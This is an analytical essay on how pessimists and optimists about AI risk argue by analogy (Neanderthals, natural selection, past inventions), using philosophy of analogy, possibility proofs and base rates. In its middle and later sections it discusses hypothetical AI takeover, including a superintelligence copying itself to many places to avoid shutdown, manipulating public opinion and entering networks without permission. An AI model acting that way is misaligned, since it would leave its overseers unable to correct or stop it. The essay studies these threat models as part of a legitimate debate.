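# Possibility proofs and base rates: how pessimists and optimists about AI risk use analogies

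## What an analogy can be used to show

People often argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by analogy with the past. Pessimists cite the Neanderthals, a human species that died out after modern humans spread into its lands, while optimists cite earlier technologies that alarmed people but didn't wipe them out. The blogger Scott Alexander compares a version of each argument in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). Humanity has produced about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed everyone. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has followed an older one in the human line (*Homo habilis* after *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* after *Homo habilis*, and so on), and each time, according to Alexander, the newer species wiped out the older one.

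One could accept both records and still not know what to expect of AI. On one reading of the dispute, people who cite the Neanderthals are showing that a catastrophe can happen, while people who cite the inventions are estimating how likely it is. If that reading is right, much of the dispute is a misunderstanding; otherwise, the two groups have a disagreement that clearer terms won't resolve.

Here, a pessimist is someone who gives a substantial probability to AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An optimist gives those outcomes a low probability, so someone who expects AI to severely damage the labour market and elections, but expects neither of these outcomes, is still an optimist. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Of the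 209 conclusions about existential risk, they classed 106 as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. Both sides use comparisons. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. His comparison does not fit easily with the idea that pessimists use analogies to show that something is possible, since it is meant to show that lasting safety is impossible.

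### The parts of an argument by analogy

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. A familiar case, the source S, resembles a case in doubt, the target T, in certain known respects. S has some further feature Q. Therefore T also has Q, or something like it. Bartha then adds the known differences between S and T, because the comparison is incomplete if it lists only the resemblances.

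A standard example is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and get their light from it, that they rotate on their axes, and that several have moons. The Earth shares these features and is full of living things, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets might also be inhabited. The two arguments about AI have the same form.

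| | Reid's planets | Successor species | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The Earth | Modern humans and Neanderthals | About a hundred major inventions |
| Target | The other planets | Advanced AI and humans | Advanced AI and humans |
| Known similarities | Orbit, sunlight, rotation, moons | One party is, or would be, the more capable | A powerful new technology that spreads widely |
| Known differences | Distance from the sun | People build AI on purpose; nobody built modern humans | A plough or a printing press pursues no goals |
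| Inferred feature | Life | The less capable party loses out | Humanity survives |

An analogy's strength can't be judged by counting similarities and differences, because a real similarity can be irrelevant to the conclusion. Bartha rejects a counting rule of this kind, using an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but the shared logical rules give no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

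How the features of the source are connected matters more. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse called the resemblances between source and target horizontal relations, and the connections among the features within each of them vertical relations. In Reid's case, the vertical question is whether having a moon, or spinning, has anything to do with there being life on Earth. For the Neanderthals, it is whether they died out because they were less capable, which no list of similarities between AI and *Homo sapiens* can answer.

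Bartha's own theory builds on this point. As Kenny Easwaran explains in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), it divides the relevant features of the source into critical and secondary ones. An analogy makes its conclusion plausible if source and target share at least one critical feature and are not known to differ in any other. Secondary features then make the analogy stronger or weaker. Later research has both weakened and strengthened Reid's argument by this test. An atmosphere and liquid water seem essential to life on Earth, so the discovery that Mars lacks them weakened the analogy. It recovered when scientists found that Mars had both several billion years ago. The cold of Mars stopped counting as a serious difference once biologists had found organisms living in Antarctic ice and rock. However, some researchers conjecture that life began in tide pools, which would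 count against the analogy because the moons of Mars are too small to have raised tides. Easwaran thinks much of an analogy's value lies in the questions it prompts, and in this case investigating them taught people something about Mars and about the origin of life on Earth.

### Two meanings of "plausible"

Suppose an analogy passes the test. Its conclusion is then plausible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two things the word can mean.

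In the probabilistic sense, calling a claim plausible means giving it some degree of belief between 0 and 1. John Stuart Mill thought of analogy this way. He held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds a little to the probability of the conclusion.

In the modal sense, a claim is plausible if it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. Plausibility in this sense has no degrees, but it requires more than bare possibility. In 1769, for example, many laws of electrical attraction were compatible with what people knew, and Joseph Priestley used an analogy to pick one out. He knew that there is no net gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density, and no electrical influence inside a hollow charged one. Since gravity weakens with the square of the distance, he reasoned that electrical force might too. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that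 a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, and guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Trials on animals and then people showed that it did kill pain. Both men needed a reason to test one hypothesis before the others, which did not require a probability, and Bartha thinks that anyone who insists on one in such cases has missed the point of the argument.

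The two meanings do not convert neatly into each other. A Bayesian, who represents all belief as probability, may assign some probability to a hypothesis because it has passed the screening, but the screening does not determine how much. Easwaran reports Bartha's example of a woman shopping for a used car. If she is still considering a car that she knows to be a red 2006 Toyota Prius, she must also consider a car that she knows only to be a red Toyota, since for all she knows it will turn out just as good. This gives her a reason to inspect the second car, but hardly a reason to think it is sound. Bartha concludes that an analogy can make a hypothesis worth investigating but can add little support beyond that, largely because it consists of facts that everybody had already taken into account.

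This limit applies to single comparisons. A tally of a hundred cases may well support a numerical estimate, but it still needs an analogy at one step, because someone has to argue that AI belongs in the same category as the plough and the printing press.

A speaker can mean an analogy in one sense while the listener takes it in the other. The response to Reid's argument may be an early example. The logician Susan Stebbing found the argument "suggestive" because it claimed so little, while Mill seems to have rejected it because we know so little about what else might matter on other planets. Bartha treats this as a clash between the rule of thumb that a modest conclusion makes an analogy more plausible and the rule that ignorance makes it weaker. The disagreement would also make sense if Stebbing thought Reid was asking readers only to consider his conclusion, while Mill thought he was asking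 them to believe it. Reid's wording doesn't settle which he meant, and Bartha says only that the argument was "perhaps" aimed at a probability.

The same thing can easily happen with the Neanderthals. A pessimist who mentions them may mean only that people ought to study what happens when a more capable rival appears. An optimist who takes this as a forecast will reply that most new things exterminate nobody, which is true but doesn't address the pessimist's point. A pessimist can also mistake the optimist's hundred inventions for a guarantee when they were offered as a rate, and then cite a single dreadful case as if it refuted the optimist. The choice of example doesn't show whether a speaker means it as a rate. Alexander presents the dozen successor species as a rate of "about 100%", mostly to show how easily anybody can find a figure to set against the optimist's "about 0%". Alexander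 calls this exchange "reference class tennis", a term borrowed from the forum LessWrong.

### Existence proofs and possibility proofs

An existence proof is an actual case that shows a kind of thing is possible. For example, a person who has swum the English Channel proves that humans can swim it, without any need to compare the swimmer with anything else. In arguments about AI, the usual example is the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is physically possible because the brain is a physical thing that has it.

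A possibility proof is weaker. It uses a case that is only similar to the one at issue to show that an outcome can happen, and makes no claim about how often. Everyone relies on such proofs. *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* (Sjölin Wirling, 2022) gives the example of an unbroken smartphone, whose owner knows that the screen can crack because other people's screens have cracked. Those broken screens are an existence proof that *some* phone screens can crack. They prove something about the owner's intact screen only because it is made like the others.

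The example draws on an account by the philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes, who holds in *Similarity and Possibility* (2017) that we learn what could happen to one thing from what has happened to others like it. Sjölin Wirling spells out the steps with horses. Milton and Clover have each jumped a fence of 1.3 metres, so they can. Enough such cases justify the generalisation that horses of that breed and size can do it. Joey is a horse of that breed and size, so he can too, even if he has never tried. Clover, a mare, has also given birth to a foal, but it does not follow that Joey can, because he is a stallion. The two horses are equally alike in both cases, but which similarities matter depends on the question. Clover's legs and build are relevant to jumping a fence but not to bearing a foal.

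A possibility proof by analogy holds only if the mechanism that produced the outcome in the source is also present in the target. The end of the Neanderthals is an existence proof that one human species can vanish after another arrives, but it is at best a possibility proof about AI. If the Neanderthals lost a competition for prey, for instance, their fate is relevant to AI only to the extent that AI and people would also compete for something. The later argument that humans could lose control to more capable AI, as other apes and hominids lost out to humans, works only if the two cases share such a mechanism.

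Sometimes there is no similar case to point to. Sjölin Wirling knows of no horse that has cleared 2.55 metres, so the right response is to suspend judgement about whether Joey could, since the lack of a possibility proof doesn't prove impossibility. Scientists often build the similar case themselves. For example, epidemiologists who wonder whether a new virus could spread through a population in a certain way make a model of the population and watch what happens in it. If the model shares the relevant features with the real population, they have learned something about what the virus could do.

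An outcome can be possible without being worth people's attention. All the air in a room could in principle gather in one corner, but nobody takes precautions against it. A pessimist who has shown that AI could cause human extinction only in this sense has not yet given anyone a reason to act. To be useful, a possibility proof has to get the outcome past Bartha's screening by describing a mechanism that one could imagine actually operating.

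### Reference classes and base rates

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells a story that is now usually used to introduce forecasting from past cases. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman then asked everyone to estimate how long it would take to finish a draft. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, according to the LitCharts study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Next he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as the others, realised that many had never finished and that the rest had taken about seven to ten years.

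The earlier curriculum teams are a reference class, the set of past cases that the new case is grouped with. The share of those teams that never finished is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within the reference class. Forecasting from that record is called taking the outside view. The team had been taking the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of their own project, such as the outline, the chapters and their good progress.

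If an outcome occurred in *k* of the *n* members of a reference class, its base rate is *k*/*n*. One case is enough to prove that the outcome can occur, so a single cracked phone proves that phones can crack, however many have survived. But to decide whether screen insurance is worth its price, you also need *n*, which means counting the phones that didn't crack. Someone who collects only cases in which the outcome occurred will always get a base rate of 1, whatever the true rate is. Those cases still prove that the outcome is possible, though one would have been enough. A person can consistently believe both that phones can crack and that they seldom do.

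### Three uses of analogy

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) applies a similar test to public discussion of AI. Barnett lists ten comparisons, including Geoffrey Hinton's to nuclear weapons and Joe Carlsmith's to an engineered virus, and complains that people choose them for the image they call up. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, relayed the idea that training an AI is like raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but may tear your face off when grown. Barnett asks why we should think of a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. The same objection applies to the evolution analogy, which compares AI training with natural selection, a process that produced humans who do not aim to spread their genes. One could just as well compare AI training with what a single human learns in a lifetime.

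Barnett says people generally use analogies to explain a new concept, to evoke a picture in the listener's head, or to supply a member of a reference class, from which one can draw a base rate or build a model. Barnett accepts the first two uses as long as nobody mistakes them for argument. An analogy that belongs to a reference class can be an argument, but it is a weak one until someone has deliberately searched for *all* the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the preferred image. By this standard, a pessimist who uses the Neanderthals to estimate a base rate must also count the less capable species that survived the arrival of a more capable one.

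The list has no entry for possibility proofs, but Barnett allows for them elsewhere in the same post, granting that the chimpanzee analogy works well if Cotra only wanted to convey the "logical possibility" of misalignment, meaning an AI whose aims are not the ones its makers intended. This concedes very little, because anything that does not contradict itself is logically possible, and the analogy is hardly needed to establish that. A pessimist would want to claim the modal plausibility that Priestley was after, which lies between logical possibility and a base rate.

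The replies to the post show how easily people overlook that middle ground. Chris Leong, a commenter, defended the chimpanzee analogy as a way to show that appearances can deceive, since many people assume that an AI will turn out well if its makers treat it as good parents treat a child. Barnett agreed that appearances can deceive, but he saw no particularly strong reason to think that they do in this case and asked for evidence. Leong had pointed out a possibility and Barnett was asking how likely it was, so neither was mistaken. Leong also proposed a remedy that would suit both camps, which is to present every analogy with a plausible rival and explain where AI lies between the two.

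Another commenter, David Manheim, doubted that asking for all the relevant cases could settle much, because people can always dispute which cases are relevant. Manheim added that Barnett's own expectations, which the post describes as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, rest on reasoning the post doesn't state. Manheim argued that an analogy at least lets a critic see what the argument is.

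## The pessimists' case: it has happened before, so it can happen

Pessimists rely mainly on two comparisons. One is about power and compares AI to the humans who displaced other apes and hominids. The other is about goals and compares AI training to natural selection. Pessimists need both because an AI would pose little threat if it were weak or if it shared its makers' goals.

### The second species argument

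The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the first comparison the gorilla problem. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he asks whether people can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same idea in a 2015 talk to answer people who think we could always switch a dangerous machine off. He asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals, who "certainly had reasons," had not flicked the off switch to humanity. Humans can be killed, but they foresee threats and plan around them, and Bostrom expected a superintelligent machine to be much better at that.

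Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, who quote both men in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), reduce the argument to three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if a new "species" outdoes us in these abilities, people will no longer decide what happens in the world, and most of what could have been good about the future will be lost.
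3. AI will be that species.

The history of other species is directly relevant only to the first step, and even there Grace and colleagues list some doubts. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. It is also unclear which abilities lead to dominance, since a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but does not dominate people. Human dominance may also depend less on individual brains than on culture, which lets people store and pass on what they learn.

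Richard Ngo, the researcher who named the argument, has a more careful version that avoids some of these objections. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) focuses on whatever abilities people use to maintain control over the world, such as coordinating large societies and deploying technology. A calculator has none of these abilities, so it isn't a counterexample to his version. The objection about culture is also weaker against it, because he expects AIs to copy themselves and learn from one another, and so to have something like a culture of their own.

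Ngo defends four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will end up in control of humanity's future. His reasons for these premises don't depend on the analogy with apes. He concludes that many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, and that such goals will sometimes grow in scope. He expects these goals to be wrong by default because human desires are complicated and our tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

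According to Ngo, there is a "significant chance" of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. That is a claim about probability, so his argument as a whole is more than a possibility proof. The analogy between AI development and human evolution is a smaller part of the argument. Ngo uses it often, and defends it by saying that humans, though not fully analogous, are "the best example we currently have" of general intelligence.

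The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is franker about how little the species comparison proves by itself. In a 2024 passage that Grace and colleagues quote, he calls it the most succinct argument for AI risk, but "very far from airtight logic". When he has only a sentence or two to make the case, he says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. One can give that advice without having any particular probability in mind.

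### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favors genes that increase inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism spreads its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Selection shaped humans by this standard over a very long time, yet hardly anyone thinks about it when deciding what to eat or whom to marry. Gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI, also works by a single standard, adjusting the numbers inside a neural network little by little to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Pessimists infer from the human case that the resulting AI may not aim at a low loss, or at what its makers meant the loss to represent.

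Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each gave a version of the analogy in 2022. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes both. Yudkowsky argues that training can correct a false belief because the belief leads to failed predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and would produce the wrong behaviour elsewhere. He therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than good aims. Soares makes the same point with apes, which ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and could not have reasoned about their genes if they had tried. Their human descendants can, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of genetic fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares expects that when an AI becomes able to master physics, bioengineering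 and psychology, its abilities will similarly leap ahead and its good behaviour will turn out to have been shallow. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

The analogy appears again in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), the book describes the "goal" of genes as making as many copies as possible of a particular molecule. The essay objects that selection favours heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. With few extra resources, an animal could fill its cells with spare copies of its genome, which would multiply the molecule without producing more offspring. The correction matters because many people want children who take after them, so they are closer to what selection favours than a comparison with molecule-counting suggests.

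Byrnes, himself mostly a pessimist, accepts evolution as an existence proof for general truths about learning algorithms, but doubts that we can use it to predict what one particular algorithm will do. He thinks training an AI is more like a human learning over a lifetime, and that the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write. Evolution then corresponds, at most, to an automated search over a handful of settings in that code.

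He therefore replaces evolution with a character called Ev, a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a brain that learns and innate drives to guide the learning, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them and hormones to prevent pregnancy. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, but some now satisfy it by staying indoors and playing video games. Ev is in the position of future programmers, who will write an AI's learning algorithm and drives and then see what it does once it can invent things they never thought of.

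Byrnes claims only that Ev is surprised by all this, not that she is unhappy with it, because she is fictional and could be given any ultimate purpose. He also admits that programmers have advantages over her. They can test an AI in a closed environment, look inside it, and above all supervise it, whereas Ev was away on Mount Olympus for 100,000 years. He grants that close supervision would make a considerable difference, but doubts that people will keep up with an AI that keeps making discoveries by itself.

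### Counterexamples to a safeguard

These comparisons are most effective against someone who claims to know of a safeguard. A single counterexample, however rare, refutes a claim that something always happens. Modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, so an established species can't always stop a newcomer. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people use condoms, so training an agent for X doesn't always produce an agent that wants X.

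A counterexample to a rule only counts against people who believe the rule. In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the pessimist Doomimir says human evolution has disproved the idea that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward. His optimistic opponent, Simplicia, agrees that the idea is dumb and says that if he ever meets someone who believes it, "I hope you manage to talk them out of it."

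A real exchange in July 2024 went much the same way. It began with Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which considers when it would be rational for an AI to try to take over the world. The AI would have to be able to make and carry out plans, and to care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. Its incentives would also have to favour the attempt, which depends on how likely it is to succeed, how much it would gain by succeeding, how badly it would fare if it failed, how much it dislikes the necessary steps, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk assume a takeover so easy that most of these considerations hardly matter.

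In a comment, Barnett gave reasons to expect peace even from AIs that do not share our values. He argued that war is wasteful and that everyone threatened by a takeover, including other AIs, would fight back. The attempt could also fail, and the losers might be shut down. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead sell its labour and buy a huge number of them. Barnett also did not expect a war to be between AIs and humans, since each side might well include both. He added that if powerful agents with different values always had an incentive to seize the world, history would contain far more attempts than it does. His own values, for example, differ in some respects from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

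Erich Grunewald replied that all of this was also true of modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence was risky for the humans, the Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, and trade might have spared both sides the risk. No single human was in charge, and humans probably often fought one another. Yet the Neanderthals died out, in Grunewald's view largely because of what humans did. Grunewald added that AI might resemble those humans by competing with us for land and energy, and by having a population that is larger than ours and grows faster. But Grunewald called the analogy "not perfect or conclusive" and only one reason among several.

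Barnett answered by separating two claims. The first is that when two populations live side by side, the less intelligent one *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence. He thought this was clearly true, although he found rather weak evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent. The second is that the more intelligent population *by default* develops goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless the two share values. He had meant to argue only against the second claim, which he thought was popular among people worried about AI.

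If humans did cause the extinction, Grunewald's example shows that costly violence, gains from trade and divided actors don't guarantee peace. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they make peace likely. Barnett's own claim, that the expected cost of a violent takeover is "not obviously smaller" than the benefits, is closer to this second one. To dispute it, we would need to know how often peace has held under such conditions, and we can't learn that from a single failure.

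The two claims also leave out an outcome that another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, found alarming. AIs might lawfully acquire nearly all the world's wealth, then lawfully reduce people's rights and numbers until a small population remained in something like a nature reserve. Barnett does not find a peaceful takeover very bad in itself, because he would extend to AIs the sympathy that we usually reserve for humans. The two differ partly about values, so facts about Neanderthals cannot fully settle their disagreement. Still, a permanent loss of control, violent or not, is one of the outcomes that separate pessimists from optimists.

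### What a counterexample does to a probability

A little arithmetic shows why the same example can transform one person's view and leave another's almost untouched. Let *q* be a person's credence that the outcome is impossible, perhaps because they believe in a safeguard that never fails. Let *r* be the probability they would give the outcome if it were possible. An impossible outcome adds nothing to the total, so their overall probability *P* is

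*P* = (*q* × 0) + (1 − *q*) × *r* = (1 − *q*)*r*.

A perfect possibility proof reduces *q* to zero and leaves *P* equal to *r*. Suppose *r* is 10%.

| Credence that it is impossible (*q*) | *P* before the proof | *P* after the proof | *P* grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 10% | about 1.05 |

The factor in the last column is 1/(1 − *q*), whatever the value of *r*. A possibility proof should therefore greatly raise the estimates only of people who were nearly sure that the outcome could not happen. It should barely change Barnett's estimate. He had already accepted that less intelligent populations sometimes die out, so his *q* was close to zero before Grunewald wrote.

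Under the formula, two people can also give the same forecast for different reasons. One optimist says 1% because she is 90% sure that some safeguard makes the catastrophe impossible, and would otherwise say 10%. Another says 1% with no such safeguard in mind, because he thinks the catastrophe is unlikely. If a pessimist convinces both that it is possible, the first will move to 10% and the second will stay at 1%. The pessimist may then think the second is stubborn, because the same argument worked on the first.

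Even a perfect proof of possibility can't raise *P* above *r*. If two people agree that AI could exterminate us, one may still put *r* at 1% and the other at 50%, and more examples of the same kind won't settle their disagreement.

Actual analogies also raise *P* by less than the table suggests. The Neanderthals are only similar to us, so their fate might reduce someone's *q* from 90% to 50%, which would raise *P* from 1% to 5%. A person may also believe in several safeguards, and someone who gives up the idea that gains from trade guarantee peace may still be confident that AI will always depend on people for electricity. The calculation assumes that *r* stays the same. An example could change *r* too, but only if it is evidence of how often such things happen, and then it is more than a possibility proof.

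### Do more intelligent species exterminate the others?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, disputes the species comparison on biological grounds. They deny that more intelligent species "naturally" exterminate less intelligent ones, and they know of no case in which the exterminator was not human. They also point to extinctions of more intelligent species caused by less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They argue that natural selection generally tends to produce cooperation between species, and that it is biologically wrong to picture species on a ladder with the most intelligent at the top.

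This is a good objection to the first step of the argument that Grace and colleagues set out, in which intelligence explains dominance. But it is less reassuring than it may seem, because a pessimist could cite the plants as another precedent. They show that one kind of organism can wipe out others without intelligence, competition or ill will, just by changing the conditions the others live in.

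Richards and colleagues' second argument concerns mechanisms. They say that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat, and that none of these applied to AI in 2023. AI could not hunt us, its effect on the climate was up to us, and it did not compete for resources because people supplied it with energy, chips and everything else it needed. A superintelligent AI would presumably notice this dependence and try to preserve us, much as we have an interest in preserving the plants that make our oxygen. They grant that if mining, shipping, chip-making and the building of power plants all ran without people, an AI might decide that humans were superfluous. But they expected such an economy to take a long time to develop, with many "checkpoints" at which people could intervene. They conclude that extinction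 by a rogue AI is very unlikely, though "not an impossibility". In terms of the formula, their whole case concerns *r*, and they have no *q* for a possibility proof to remove.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply to the argument from checkpoints. They distinguish the checkpoint before someone builds a superintelligence from those after. They argue that the later ones would offer little protection, because a superintelligence, by the usual definition, greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, and break into military networks without anyone granting it access. Expanding on Bostrom's point about the off switch, they add that if it expected people to try to shut it down, it could copy itself to many places beforehand.

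The earlier checkpoint is the decision whether to build such a system. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it is the only one we need, and he advises of a malevolent doomsday computer, "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues find this checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and then agree to stop. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers understand little of how their models work. In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory joined.

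The reply is strong against anyone who regards the checkpoints as a guarantee. But its first half follows almost entirely from the definition of a superintelligence, and Richards and colleagues could answer that people will meet most of the checkpoints long before anything fits that definition. Carlsmith suspects that many sceptics about an AI takeover doubt that AI will reach such a level, and that they would worry much more if they assumed it would. Much of the disagreement over checkpoints is therefore about whether robots and automated factories will come before or after an AI that can outwit everybody, and the fate of the Neanderthals doesn't help to settle that.

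### Chimpanzees, dogs and hens

Barnett's remark that a golden retriever would serve as well as a chimpanzee doesn't weaken a possibility proof, even if one can find a pleasant animal for every alarming one. If someone claims that a loving upbringing always produces a gentle adult, one lovingly raised chimpanzee that attacks its owner refutes the claim, however many retrievers are friendly. The retrievers show that a gentle adult is also possible.

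The retriever may well be the better guide to what will happen. People bred dogs to be good company, whereas nobody designed the chimpanzee. Barnett expects AIs to be more like dogs, because people will train them on human culture, evaluate and inspect them, and keep the ones they like.

The characters in Davis's dialogue argue about this comparison. Simplicia thinks that if we bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, they would still be approximately loyal when they began to surpass us. Doomimir reminds her that breeding can go wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae instead of ones that had fewer offspring. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got hens that bullied their neighbours into laying fewer.

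Simplicia accepts the examples but thinks they would surprise only a breeder who had not thought carefully about what he was selecting for. She adds that AI developers can supervise far more closely than any breeder. The only feedback in natural selection was which genes became more common, while a developer can train a network on billions of examples of the behaviour he wants. Doomimir is not persuaded, because he thinks a system trained on human approval will naturally look good to humans, whatever its real goals are. Both accept that selection can produce unwanted results. They disagree about whether a careful trainer could foresee and prevent them, and the hens are only weak evidence on that question.

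### Did human evolution go wrong?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts the evolution analogy but draws the opposite lesson from it. He says that humans are an enormous success if we score evolution by the number of copies of human genes, with a score more than 10,000 times that of a typical species of great ape. The catastrophe that people fear from AI corresponds to a score of zero, and nothing like it happened. Cannell argues that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, we should find the remains of earlier civilisations that died out this way, such as ruined cities built by elephants or dinosaurs, but he knows of none.

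Commenters objected that Cannell was using the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, which can happen even as the total number of copies falls. One commenter imagined a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. The gene would spread to every member of the species even if it drove the species extinct. People do badly by this standard, since many knowingly have fewer children than they could. Byrnes observes that if people really aimed at genetic fitness, men would bid their life savings to donate sperm. Cannell answered that the exact definition was a detail, because humanity had not failed so far by any reasonable measure, and that citing our future extinction by AI as evidence would be circular.

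The commenters seem to be right about how selection works, but Cannell's main point still holds. Human evolution produced a clear mismatch between what selection favoured and what people want, and this has not led to disaster for human genes. The case can therefore serve as a possibility proof of such a mismatch, but not of one that ends in disaster. To show that disaster is possible, a pessimist has to return to the Neanderthal example or find a new argument.

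Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questions whether there was much of a mismatch. He argues that selection favoured traits such as eating when hungry, which most of us still have, and that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait but was never itself selected for. If the analogy holds, developers who keep rewarding the same property throughout training should expect an AI that has it. Byrnes agrees that we still have the old drives, but thinks modern life shows that knowing this would have done little to help Ev predict it.

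### Does AI training resemble evolution?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes the most radical criticism, denying that evolution is relevant at all. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) starts from the fact that natural selection alters a species' genes once per generation, while brains learn all the time. Even if a brain makes only two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. If only one part in 10,000 is passed on, Pope calculates, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

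This explains why human abilities grew so suddenly and suggests that AI abilities won't do the same. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. They don't run billions of steps of learning, delete the result, and slightly adjust the code before starting again, so AI has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover.

Pope thinks the lesson about goals fails for a similar reason. Each of us learns from birth in the world we live in, so a modern human and an ancestral one are the products of two separate training runs. People often describe modern humans instead as creatures trained on the savannah and then moved to a world with supermarkets. Because the training runs are separate, the difference in behaviour between modern and ancestral humans can't show how a single trained system will act when its surroundings change.

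Pope argues that once we know why human evolution went as it did, and know that the cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution even as an illustration. He compares it to an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company have been fitting landmines in place of hubcaps. Other carmakers need to worry about fires in the fuel tank, but they have nothing to learn from EVO-Inc.

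If Pope is right, the analogy fails even as a possibility proof, because the two cases share no mechanism. That would not make the outcome impossible, and he doesn't claim that it is. He says AI might still advance very quickly if AIs do AI research or gather new data for their own training. He expects the methods for controlling AI to hold up fairly well in either situation, judging by how well existing methods have survived past improvements in AI.

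Byrnes accepts much of what Pope says about evolution, so he invented Ev, whose story does not depend on selection among genes. But he thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. Besides passing ideas on, people judge which ones make sense and build on the good ones without limit. An AI that could do all of this would keep creating situations unlike any in its training, and its makers would have to guess, as Ev did, what its drives would lead to in them.

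Pessimists also hold on to evolution, despite its faults, because it is, in Doomimir's words, "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". By an outer loop he means a process such as natural selection or gradient descent, which keeps whatever scores well without understanding what it is making. Evolution is therefore our only evidence of what such a process can produce when the product is as intelligent as a human.

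The only example of something is worth studying, but it isn't necessarily representative. There may also be more than one example. Every human brain acquires its values by learning under the influence of innate rewards, and if this is the right comparison, there are billions of examples. One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* prefers this comparison, partly because it offers so many examples and partly because the brain's learning resembles the training of a language model more closely than evolution does. The commenter notes that it does not lead to the same conclusions.

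*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that no genome could ensure that every adult, however they grew up, wanted something as abstract as genetic fitness, so evolution's failure to do so tells us little. Developers have an easier task because they adjust the network itself, which corresponds to the brain, and some human brains do hold abstract goals of this sort.

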